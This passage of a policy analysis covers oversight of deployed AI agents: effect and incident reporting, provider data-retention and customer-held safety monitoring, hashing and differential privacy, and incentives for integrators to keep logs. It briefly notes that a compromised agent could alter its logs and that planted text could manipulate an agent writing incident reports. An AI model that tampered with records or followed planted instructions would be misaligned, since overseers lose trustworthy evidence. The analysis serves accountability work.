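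The provider may delete its records of an agent's session before the integrator does. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. If a customer disputes an agent's action two months later, the integrator may still have its log after the provider has deleted the model's inputs and outputs. Reporting effects promptly could let the provider know which sessions to preserve.

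Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to extend this work to security incidents, for which they found no reporting standard specific to agents. They also propose recording every read and write to the agent's memory, who delegated the task, and which identity the agent used for each tool call. They distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. A firm may design its agent to ask for approval, but a user may approve all payments in advance. An investigator with only the design documents would assume that a person had checked the payment.

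The experts also identified ways to attack the reports. Someone who knows the reporting format can design an attack that the required fields don't capture, and a compromised agent may alter the logs behind a report. If the firm uses an agent to write its incident reports, planted text could manipulate that agent too.

Different companies hold different parts of the evidence. In a research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that responsibility for the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Ezell and colleagues make recommendations to developers and deployers, but an agent's integrator may be neither the model's developer nor the company that uses the agent. A workable scheme would have to assign each record to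 whoever runs the software that creates it.

### Reports from affected outsiders

The first person to notice an effect may have no relationship with the provider or the integrator. In the invoice case, this could be the supplier's bookkeeper, who finds 9,600 euros instead of the expected 4,800. In the hiring case, it could be a rejected applicant.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. Both channels send reports to an authority rather than to the provider, and they would not cover most everyday errors.

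A provider could take complaints through its own channel, but it would have to match each one to a session. OpenAI lets users include a conversation ID when they report a problem, which staff can use to find the right records. The bookkeeper has no conversation ID and may not know that an agent made the payment. If the bank sent the session identifier and tool call number with the payment, the bookkeeper could copy them into a form. The provider could then find the session and ask the invoice firm for an effect report.

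Outsiders can also file false reports, perhaps to get a competitor's agent blocked. An identifier that matches a real session shows only that the sender has seen the identifier, so the provider should investigate the complaint rather than treat it as proof of harm. The bookkeeper may also have a reason not to report the error, since the supplier has received twice what it was owed.

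## Customer privacy and confidentiality

An honest effect report on the double payment shows the provider which supplier the invoice firm uses, what the firm pays and that it is waiting for a refund. The provider needs some of this to understand the error. But once the provider holds the report, its staff can read it, thieves can steal it and courts can demand it. Logs, receipts and telemetry create the same problem.

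### What fuller records would expose

A year of the invoice agent's logs would show what the firm pays each supplier, including its discounts and late payments. A competitor could use those figures to undercut the firm. The logs would also contain personal data about people who never dealt with the provider, such as a sole trader's bank account number or a bookkeeper's name in an email. A hiring agent's logs would include the CVs of rejected applicants, who probably don't know which company supplied the model.

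Credentials are the most dangerous content in a log. If an agent's harness logs the token it uses at a firm's bank, anyone who reads the log can pay bills as the firm until the token expires. Software can remove most tokens before writing an entry because they have recognisable formats, but prices and names in ordinary text are harder to detect.

The provider already receives much of this customer information in the conversation, but records of what an agent's actions did would add information the model never needed. For example, a bank statement that shows a second payment also lists salaries and rent.

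Central storage increases each of these risks. An attacker who breaks into a provider may get the records of thousands of companies, rather than the one company's records they would get from the invoice firm. Governments can also demand records from a provider and sometimes forbid it to tell the customer.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep data

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish retention terms for their APIs. The table summarises Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's developer documentation. The terms cover prompts and replies, including tool calls and tool results.

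| Arrangement | How long the company keeps prompts and replies |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, most models | Not kept by default |
| Anthropic, its most capable models | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Not stored after the reply goes out |
| Anthropic, sessions flagged by its safety systems | Up to two years, even under zero retention |
| OpenAI, default | Usually up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse |
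| OpenAI, zero retention | Not kept, except images that may show child sexual abuse |

Both companies require customers to apply for zero retention. OpenAI can also withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. In one form of withdrawal, OpenAI stores the content encrypted and keeps its staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. In the other, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

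Anthropic's two-year rule means that a false alarm can turn a session the customer expected to vanish into a long-lived record.

Zero retention is also hard to combine with proposals for providers to run more of the tools. On Anthropic's platform, it doesn't cover hosted code execution, the connector to outside tool servers, or managed agents that the customer doesn't host. It does cover requests that use tools the integrator runs itself, such as shell commands. It also covers hosted web search, because Anthropic stores nothing after the response. But in general, a customer that wants the strictest confidentiality has to keep its agent's actions off-platform, where the provider can see the least.

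The 30-day retention minimum began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends it to the four later models in those two lines and explains that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular with customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them.

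The title of Willing's article slightly overstates what Anthropic did. The retention requirement is still the default for these models. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for their own internal applications. A software company that sells an invoice agent to other firms would need a separate agreement with Anthropic.

### Monitoring records in the customer's storage

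Both companies are now replacing retention on their own servers with records that the customer stores. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a system called Private Safety Processing. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, written by a consultancy, adds details from OpenAI's implementation guide. Together they describe this process:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for monitoring, or a sampling rule selects it.
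2. OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the stored record, but no copy.
4. Automated systems read related records together and look for patterns.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share content with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

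Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automatically checks a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials and sends alerts to the customer's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The alerts contain no prompts or replies, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays for storage and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, has to find people to review the alerts.

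These records would not reveal the double payment, because they contain only what passed between the harness and the model. Neither company describes extending its system to the integrator's own logs, though the design seems well suited to it. If the invoice firm put its tool server's log in the same storage, an automated check could find two orders for one proposal and raise an alert. No employee of the provider would need to learn the supplier's name, but the check would still depend on the firm supplying its log honestly.

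Customer storage could also help with late reports. Under ordinary zero retention, the provider has already discarded its record of the proposed payment when the clerk's corrected report arrives the next morning, so it can't match the two. If the firm keeps the record in its own storage, software could still match them there.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the data as evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted and API traffic not covered by zero retention. OpenAI's duty to save new data ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT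 conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had stored none of their data. Customer-held monitoring records weaken this protection, because a supplier suing the invoice firm could ask the court for up to 30 days of the agent's conversations, which would not exist under ordinary zero retention. The firm would at least know about the request and could contest it.

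### Purpose, amount and storage time

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits records about identifiable people. It doesn't protect a limited company's prices, whose confidentiality depends on contracts and trade secret law.

A company must state why it collects personal data and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. If the invoice firm logs approvals to investigate errors, it can't simply use the same log to rank its clerks by speed. Anthropic describes itself as a data processor for its API, meaning it handles personal data on the customer's behalf. But a provider that collected effect reports for its own safety research would be deciding the purpose itself, so it would need its own legal basis and would normally have to inform the people concerned, including the supplier's bookkeeper.

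The data must be limited to what the purpose requires. To match the payment with the model's proposal, an investigator needs the session identifier, the tool call number, the amount and the time. The investigator needs the email thread about the invoice only to find out why the model proposed the payment.

The purpose must also justify how long data is kept. GDPR has no general ban on a supplier keeping personal data for 30 days, but it requires a reason for that period, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR is too broad. Slow attacks and the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems are reasons to keep some logs longer. A public append-only log is hard to reconcile with any time limit, because nobody can delete its entries.

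### Statistics about many customers

A provider doesn't need to read anyone's invoices to find out how often agents pay the same bill twice. Anthropic studies usage with a method called Clio. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group, and the system discards groups that come from too few accounts. Researchers see the descriptions of the remaining groups instead of the conversations.

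A minimum group size doesn't always keep an individual customer's data private. Suppose a provider publishes no figures for groups of fewer than ten customers. It reports that 40 firms in a region had 112 duplicate payments last month, and that the 39 firms outside the chemical industry had 95. Both groups meet the minimum, but anyone can subtract and learn that the region's only chemical firm had 17.

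Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published figures. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ only in whether one customer is included. A randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A small ε means the published figure would be almost equally likely with or without any given customer's data, so it reveals little about that customer.

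Suppose the provider publishes the number of firms that had at least one duplicate payment. One firm can change this count by at most 1. With ε = 1, a standard method adds noise that keeps the published figure within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. One firm might change the total number of duplicates by much more. The provider could count at most 20 per firm, but the noise would then be 20 times as large, usually within about 60. That would obscure a total of 112 but make little difference to a total of 50,000.

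Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy for summary statistics about agents, and it suits that purpose. But each new figure about the same customers weakens the protection. Ten figures, each with ε = 1, together guarantee only ε = 10. That is very weak, because one customer's data could then change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 22,000. Differential privacy also can't help anyone investigate a single disputed payment, because it hides the record the investigator needs.

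### Guessing a payment from its hash

Another approach is to store only hashes and disclose the contents when someone has a good reason to ask. Suppose a receipt contains H(supplier ‖ amount) instead of the supplier and the amount. The firm can later give an auditor both values, and the auditor can check them by recomputing the hash.

A stranger who gets the receipt can't reverse the hash but can guess what went into it. With 500 suppliers and one million possible amounts, which is every amount to the cent up to 10,000 euros, the number of candidates is

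500 × 1,000,000 = 500,000,000.

A machine that tests a billion hashes a second can try all the candidate payments to a firm's known suppliers in half a second. An outsider who finds a match learns whom the firm paid and how much. Even without a list of suppliers, the machine could check a register of 30 million companies in a little over eight hours.

To prevent this, the bank can generate a secret random value *r* of 128 bits for each receipt and store

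H(*r* ‖ supplier ‖ amount).

The bank gives *r* to the firm but leaves it out of the receipt, so the stranger would have to guess *r* as well. At the same speed, trying every value of *r* for one supplier and one amount would take about 10²² years. To show the auditor what the receipt records, the firm hands over *r*, the supplier and the amount. The firm can't lie about the payment, because false values would give a different hash.

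If each payment's hash includes a fresh random value, the double payment would produce two unrelated hashes, and an outsider with both receipts couldn't tell that the second order repeated the first. If outsiders need to detect repeated orders, the bank and the firm can share one secret value per session. Identical orders then produce identical hashes, and strangers still can't guess the contents. But disclosing that value for one payment lets whoever receives it guess the contents of every other payment in the session.

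Real designs don't always include such a value. Hu and colleagues put plain hashes of quoted text in their receipts. This is harmless because the receipts also contain the text, and the hashes are only used to detect changes to it. But if an integrator removed the text to protect privacy and left the hashes, a short passage such as "invoice total 4,800 euros" would be easy to guess.

Data protection law may also still apply to a record stored as a plain hash. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the person. A holder who can do so with half a second of computing seems to have such means. If the hash includes a secret value *r*, the firm can delete *r* and the payment details when it no longer needs them, which makes the hash left in an append-only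 log useless to anyone. But the firm can then no longer prove what it paid, so a dishonest firm might delete them early.

### Choosing who can open a record

Encryption lets the writer of a record choose in advance who can read it. In Sello, for example, the bank encrypts a receipt for the agent's owner. The choice is hard to correct later. If the owner loses the private key, nobody can read the receipts, and if a thief copies the key, the owner can't make old receipts secret again.

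Encryption also can't hide a record from the software that analyses it. The automated monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic need readable text to work. Customer-held keys protect the stored copies, and a customer that withdraws its key also stops the monitoring.

If the customer holds the records, it can destroy evidence of its own mistakes. Private Safety Processing offers some protection, because OpenAI's index should show that a stored record is missing, though OpenAI couldn't tell what was in it. An auditor investigating the invoice firm would therefore prefer a custodian that is neither the firm nor the provider. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data.

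The custodian doesn't have to be able to read the record on its own. Cryptographers can split a key into three shares so that any two recover the key and one alone reveals nothing. The firm, the custodian and the auditor could each hold one. If the firm refused to cooperate over the double payment, the other two could open the record without it. The firm therefore has to trust them not to collude to open records improperly. The custodian would need to be paid, and if it served many firms, it would be a new target for thieves and court orders.

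### What encryption leaves visible

Records can reveal who used which service, when and how often, even when nobody can read their contents. In Sello, for example, the token's hash, the ID of the bank's key and the time of logging remain readable.

Suppose the invoice firm's agent keeps one token for months and the bank's receipts go into a public log. The supplier knows roughly when the bank sent its payment, so it looks for receipts logged at that time and finds several candidate tokens. A second payment a month later probably narrows them to one. The supplier can then follow every receipt under that token, including those from other services. If the number of receipts per day falls from forty to five, the supplier may suspect that the firm is running out of money and demand payment in advance.

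When an agent acts for an individual, the pattern of its messages can reveal more than their contents. If a person's agent contacts a cancer clinic every three weeks, the schedule alone suggests that the person is receiving chemotherapy.

Using a new token for every session stops the supplier from linking the firm's receipts across sessions, although the firm then has to keep track of many tokens. Services could also publish all of a day's receipts at midnight so that their times no longer match individual payments, but this would delay discovery of the second payment by up to a day. The log's operator can see who searches for which token, but an owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log.

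Zero retention doesn't remove this kind of data either, because a provider that bills by usage has to record how much each account used. OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as system data, which its promise to store customers' content in a chosen region doesn't cover.

### Surveillance and the power of a few companies

Chan and colleagues, who proposed making agents more visible, also present the case against it. If agents take over many of a person's activities, a record of the agents is close to a record of the person. It may be easier to compile than one made by watching the person, because the agents' activity passes through a few companies. Governments or those companies could abuse the record. Cloud companies are the obvious place to monitor agents that people run on rented computers, and a handful of these companies dominate the market.

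Visibility rules could also strengthen large providers. If banks accepted only agents from certified providers, customers would have to use those providers even if the providers logged too much or their agents worked badly in the customer's language. Large providers might influence the certification rules to suit themselves.

The lack of a record can also harm users. Surapani and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task should be able to see what the agent did with their authority and contest the result. If the bank blamed the finance manager for the second payment, the manager would want a record showing that the agent proposed only one payment.

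Chan and colleagues would therefore keep records but limit who sees them, according to the risk of the activity, the detail required and the reason for asking. Applied to the invoice agent, the limits might look like this:

| Who asks | Reason | What they receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's researchers | Estimating how often agents pay twice | Statistics about many customers |
| Provider's safety team | Finding a fault that affects several firms | Relevant records without names |
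| Auditor | Resolving the disputed payment | The full records of session 7f3a |
| Police | Investigating a named suspect | Identifiable records, after an independent party approves |

A precedent comes from financial regulation, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold so that it can view their accounts at different brokers together.

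Limiting access is a reasonable answer to the surveillance objection when something enforces the limits. An internal policy is weak protection because a company can change it or a government can override it. Customer-held keys and split keys are stronger because the provider can't open stored records alone. These limits do less to address the power of large providers, for which Chan and colleagues suggest free software for agent identifiers, independent certifiers, and requirements that apply only to high-risk services or to businesses above a certain size.

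So far, large customers have gained the most control over their records. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with more than 100 organisations and consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100. Companies can apply for zero retention, but a sole trader who runs an invoice agent on an Anthropic consumer plan can't get it.

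## Why integrators would comply or refuse

Even where privacy safeguards work, an integrator may refuse to share records because they cost money to produce and others can use them against it. Suppose a software company sells the invoice agent to other firms, and the company's retry code pays a supplier twice. The log showing the error would also be a customer's best evidence against the company.

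### Who pays and who gains

| Mechanism | Who does the work | Who gains most | What it can cost the integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifiers | Integrator signs requests, services check them | Services, which can trace and block agents | Easier for services to block its agents |
| Activity logs | Integrator | Auditors and injured customers | Evidence of its own mistakes |
| Receipts signed by a service | Service | The agent's owner | Evidence it can't edit |
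| Attested software | Integrator | Auditors | A slower agent and code open to inspection |
| Real-time monitoring | Provider | Provider, and people the agent might harm | Delays and false alarms |
| Effect reports | Integrator | Provider and its other customers | A written admission of each error |

Integrators also have reasons to keep good logs, especially if they use their own agents. A firm that builds its own invoice agent loses the 4,800 euros itself, whereas a company that sells the agent loses nothing unless the customer notices and complains. For the firm using its own agent, a log that reveals the second payment can save more than it costs, though sending that log to the model's provider brings little extra benefit.

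### A condition for compliance

An integrator that cares only about money will comply when

*B* + *qF* > *C* + *D*.

*B* is its own benefit from complying, *q* the chance that someone catches a refusal, *F* the loss if they do, *C* the running cost and *D* the expected cost of disclosure. Some invented annual figures show how this works. The firm recovers about four duplicate payments, so *B* is 20,000 euros. Engineers and storage cost 40,000. The firm sees a 3% chance that its records will lead to a million-euro claim it would otherwise have escaped, so *D* is 30,000. If caught refusing, it would lose business worth 500,000. Then

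*q* > (*C* + *D* − *B*) / *F* = (40,000 + 30,000 − 20,000) / 500,000 = 10%.

With no enforcement, complying leaves the firm 50,000 euros worse off, so it refuses. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Chance of getting caught must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| Free software cuts the running cost to 10,000 | 4% |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of disclosure to 10,000 | 6% |
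| A discount raises the firm's benefit to 50,000 | 4% |
| An easy alternative cuts the loss to 200,000 | 25% |
| The firm has a lot to hide, so disclosure costs 300,000 | 64% |

Free software and legal protection together would make costs equal benefits, and almost any chance of getting caught would then be enough.

If the provider, services and the public together gain more than 50,000 euros from the firm's records, they could pay the firm enough to comply and still benefit. Part of *D* is compensation, which isn't a loss to society because it only moves money from the firm to the person it harmed, but it still gives the firm a reason to refuse.

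An integrator's chance of getting caught for not complying depends heavily on the mechanism. A bank that requires signed requests will notice a missing signature on the first order, but nobody can tell from a log alone that an entry is missing. A logging rule can therefore fail even if it carries a heavy penalty. An integrator can also comply in form only, by sending automatic reports that just repeat the word "paid", so enforcers have to check the quality of the reports as well as their number.

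### Services that refuse unidentified agents

A service can turn an agent away before it acts, so an integrator that refuses to identify its agent can lose access immediately. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could restrict access for agents that lack an identifier from a trusted company. In their paper on IDs, they recommend a milder approach, which is to let agents without an ID use the service at a limited rate so that a malfunctioning one would do less damage. Services could also reward integrators for complying by letting agents with an ID skip CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to block software.

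Payment networks are well placed to set such terms because a card payment can't go through without them. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* reports that Visa's arrangement with OpenAI includes spending limits and mandatory approvals, and that the agent can use a customer's card only at approved retailers. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, in November. Visa and Mastercard have also released products for managing the risks of agents. Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the two are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

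McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that this joint work is meant to simplify agent payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong safeguards. A shared protocol could let an integrator do the work once instead of once per network. It would also make the integration more useful, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

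These schemes mainly help the network decide whether to accept a payment. If the invoice firm's tool server sent two orders with the same valid credential, the network might accept both. The model's provider also couldn't tell from the credential how many payments went through.

Some services refuse agents altogether. In October, Royal Bank of Canada told customers that it would block third-party personal agents from direct access to online banking over concerns about fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). When a service blocks a whole class of agents, an agent that identifies itself as one of them loses access it might have gained by imitating a person. Services can therefore encourage identification only if they treat identified agents better than disguised ones.

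Perplexity faced this choice with Comet, its browser agent. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be allowed to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity then declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Whatever Amazon's motive, Perplexity would have lost access to a major shop by identifying Comet and gained nothing there in return.

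In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon accounts. A US appeals court vacated that order on 4 August and sent the case back (*Amazon v. Perplexity*, Smith, 2026). *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so in the court's view the user accesses Amazon's computers, and Amazon's claim under hacking law would probably fail. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026).

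The ruling reduces but doesn't remove the risk an integrator takes by disguising such an agent. Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. The ruling may also not protect a software company whose own servers log in to a customer's bank, because the court relied on Perplexity's servers not logging in to customers' accounts.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose a trade that would give agents a reason to identify themselves. An agent would say what it is and whom it acts for or, on sites that people can use anonymously, only that someone has authorised it. In return, websites would publish their rules for agents and restrict them only as far as necessary to prevent concrete harm. A website could not restrict agents to protect its own competing agent, but it could do so to prevent fraud or limit server load.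 Some platforms told the researchers that an agent handling a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

This trade would have suited both Perplexity's users and Amazon's security staff, but Amazon would have had to give a competitor access. Pattison and colleagues therefore look to legislation and to the US Federal Trade Commission, which could treat secretly degrading agents' access as consumer deception.

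### What providers can ask for

A provider can withhold its model from customers who don't meet its conditions. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking for a government-issued ID before an organisation could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, loosens restrictions on security work for users who verify their identity. Such conditions are fairly easy to enforce, because the provider checks the ID before it grants access. But identifying a customer doesn't show the provider what that customer's agent does later.

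Effect reports would be harder to enforce. The provider can see when a report is missing, but it can't tell a false report from a true one without other evidence. It could ask a random sample of customers for bank statements, much as a tax authority audits some returns.

Customers would probably resist requests for ledgers or bank statements. Some could not accept even Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which asked for much less because it covered only text they were already sending to Anthropic.

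Providers could take a friendlier approach and offer discounts for effect reports. In 2025, OpenAI offered eligible API customers free daily usage if they let it use their traffic to improve its models. To persuade the invoice firm in the example above without any enforcement, a discount would have to be worth 50,000 euros a year, which is half the bill if the firm spends 100,000 euros a year on models. The provider could spend less by paying only for reports on a random sample of calls. At 5 euros each, 10,000 checked reports would cost it 50,000 euros across all its customers. However, the offer would mostly attract integrators with little to hide, so the measured error rate would probably be too low.

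Reports would help providers find faults that many customers share and see which of the model's actions had failed. But a provider that asks customers for more reporting than its rivals do may lose business to them. When Anthropic required retention, OpenAI offered a more private alternative. If every large provider asked for the same reports, none would lose customers to another, but each would still be tempted to ask for a little less.

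Knowing about harm can also increase a provider's legal risk. Suppose 50 firms tell a provider that its model often repeats payments after a timeout. If the provider does nothing and another firm loses money, the 50 reports are evidence that it knew about the problem. Some reports may also trigger its legal duty to notify authorities of serious incidents. A provider that never asked for reports could more easily claim that it didn't know. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive not to ask by holding providers responsible for what they should have known, or by being more lenient with providers that act promptly on reports.

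### Procurement, insurance and liability

A company that buys an agent can require good records in the contract, and a seller that refuses risks losing the sale. Chan and colleagues expect large corporations to have considerable influence here, since they could avoid AI systems that lack IDs. But buyers also use their influence to demand confidentiality. An April 2025 US government memorandum on buying AI tells agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. A buyer is therefore more likely to ask for logs for its own use than to let the seller send them to the model's provider.

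Insurers need records to price policies and investigate claims. If an insurer cut the invoice firm's premium by 15,000 euros for keeping a complete log, complying would save the firm money once the chance of getting caught exceeded 7%, instead of 10%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard. Other insurers are withdrawing from covering AI. In January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for US insurers, let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Such exclusions could push integrators to buy specialised insurance and keep whatever records its sellers require.

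Lawmakers could also reduce liability for companies that keep good records. Chan and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to requiring services to turn away agents without identifiers. They note that US regulators can consider a company's compliance with health privacy standards when setting fines, and that the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed shielding companies that follow best practice from private lawsuits. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially follow a recognised risk management framework. This defence rewards careful management in general, so a company could qualify without recording each of its agents' actions.

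A complete liability shield for integrators would leave the people an agent harmed to bear the loss. A fairer version would reduce fines for integrators that keep and disclose records but leave compensation unchanged. This would reduce the cost of disclosure less, because compensation makes up much of that cost.

The law can instead put companies that withhold records at a disadvantage in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence under a court order, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The injured person starts the inquiry, so an integrator can't avoid it simply by keeping quiet. However, the duty covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never kept a log might avoid it. The directive also protects only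 individuals who suffer injury or damage to their property or data, so it doesn't cover the invoice firm's overpayment.

Existing reporting duties also miss most everyday errors. Lawmakers who required integrators to log every action would have to pay for inspections too. An inspector who visits one firm in twenty each year catches at most 5% of refusals, so a fine of 500,000 euros wouldn't persuade the firm in the example, and the fine would have to exceed a million. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could instead require banks and other important services to obtain IDs from the agents they deal with. That seems easier to enforce, because there are far fewer banks than companies building agents.

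### Integrators with the most to hide

Voluntary schemes miss the integrators that auditors most want to see. If the other figures stay the same, a firm that would lose 480,000 euros or more by disclosing will refuse even when it is certain to get caught. This group includes both fraudsters and honest firms that know their software is badly flawed.

Widespread compliance would help even if some integrators refused. If nearly all honest agents carry identifiers, a bank can examine the remaining automated traffic more closely, provided it can tell a disguised agent from a person. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for proof of human identity before high-risk actions, but acknowledge that agents could use forged or stolen documents. They also expect many integrators to prefer a service's official interface for agents because it is more convenient and reliable than imitating a person's clicks.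 A service that requires an identifier there would get one from lazy and careless integrators, but probably not from a determined fraudster.

### Switching to open-weight models

An integrator that dislikes a provider's conditions can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines. No provider can then see the tool calls or cut off access. The threat of losing access to a provider's model weakens as open-weight models improve, because the integrator loses less by switching. Companies also switch for legitimate reasons, as Hugging Face did after commercial models refused its security work.

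Switching models doesn't affect rules that apply to the agent's actions. A bank can demand the same identifier no matter which model proposed the payment, and a buyer or insurer can demand the same log. This is a good reason to put the main requirements on access to services rather than access to models. Chan and colleagues add that cloud companies could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they use identifiers or logs. But an invoice agent that shares one rented server with other software would be too small for the cloud company to notice.

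Strict conditions can reduce visibility. If a provider requires effect reports and a tenth of its customers leave for open-weight models, it can no longer see those customers' tool calls. It would have to weigh that loss against better information about the customers who stay.

### Why no service issued Sello receipts

No service had adopted Sello when Figuera published it in May 2026, and when he addressed why any would, his answer was "they wouldn't". Issuing receipts takes little computing, but the work would mainly help the bank's customers check on their agents, and the bank's receipts for the double payment would prove that it had executed both orders. The condition for compliance therefore applies to services as well as integrators, and in this case services get almost no benefit from complying and face almost no penalty for refusing.

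Figuera describes three ways this could change. A regulator could require receipts. The EU's logging rules for high-risk systems might be a starting point, but they don't require evidence signed by an outside service. Customers might pay more for services that issue receipts, although few customers know what a receipt is. The most promising idea is to tie receipts to payment, so that a service is paid only after it signs a receipt for the work. Payment networks could impose this rule on every seller at once.

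So far, companies have supported agent identification when they benefit from it. Visa and Mastercard are building ways to recognise agents because fraud costs them and their banks money. Signed web requests mainly help websites, and hardly any prominent agents used them at the end of 2025.

### Free certificates and the risk of gatekeeping

Encrypted web connections once had a similar problem, because a website needed a certificate that took money and effort to get. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, made certificates free and automated the process, while browsers began warning visitors about sites without one. Chan and colleagues describe how encryption became normal without a central authority enforcing it, and they propose similar free software that would let anyone attach an identifier to an agent.

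The spread of HTTPS suggests that compliance can be made cheaper. Let's Encrypt reduced what websites had to spend, and browser warnings made refusal visible and damaging. But a certificate reveals little that a website would want to hide, whereas an agent's identifier lets others trace what the agent did, and free software can't reduce the harm that disclosure could do to an integrator.

Free software also partly addresses the complaint that identification rules favour large firms. A small integrator may be unable to get on a bank's short list of approved companies at any price, but if the bank accepts any agent with a valid identifier, the integrator needs only the software. Pattison and colleagues warn that a platform could still use security as an excuse to exclude rivals. They consider their proposals close to the AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion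 draft in June 2026.

Narrower duties would reduce the burden further. Chan and colleagues would start with actions that can do serious damage, such as large financial transactions, contacting people, or ordering dangerous chemicals. A bank might require an identifier only for payments above 10,000 euros, which would exempt most small firms' agents. The bank would have to add up related payments, or an agent could split a 50,000-euro order into six payments below the threshold. The invoice agent's two payments of 4,800 euros would also be exempt, so records of everyday errors like this one would still depend on the firm's own reasons for keeping them.
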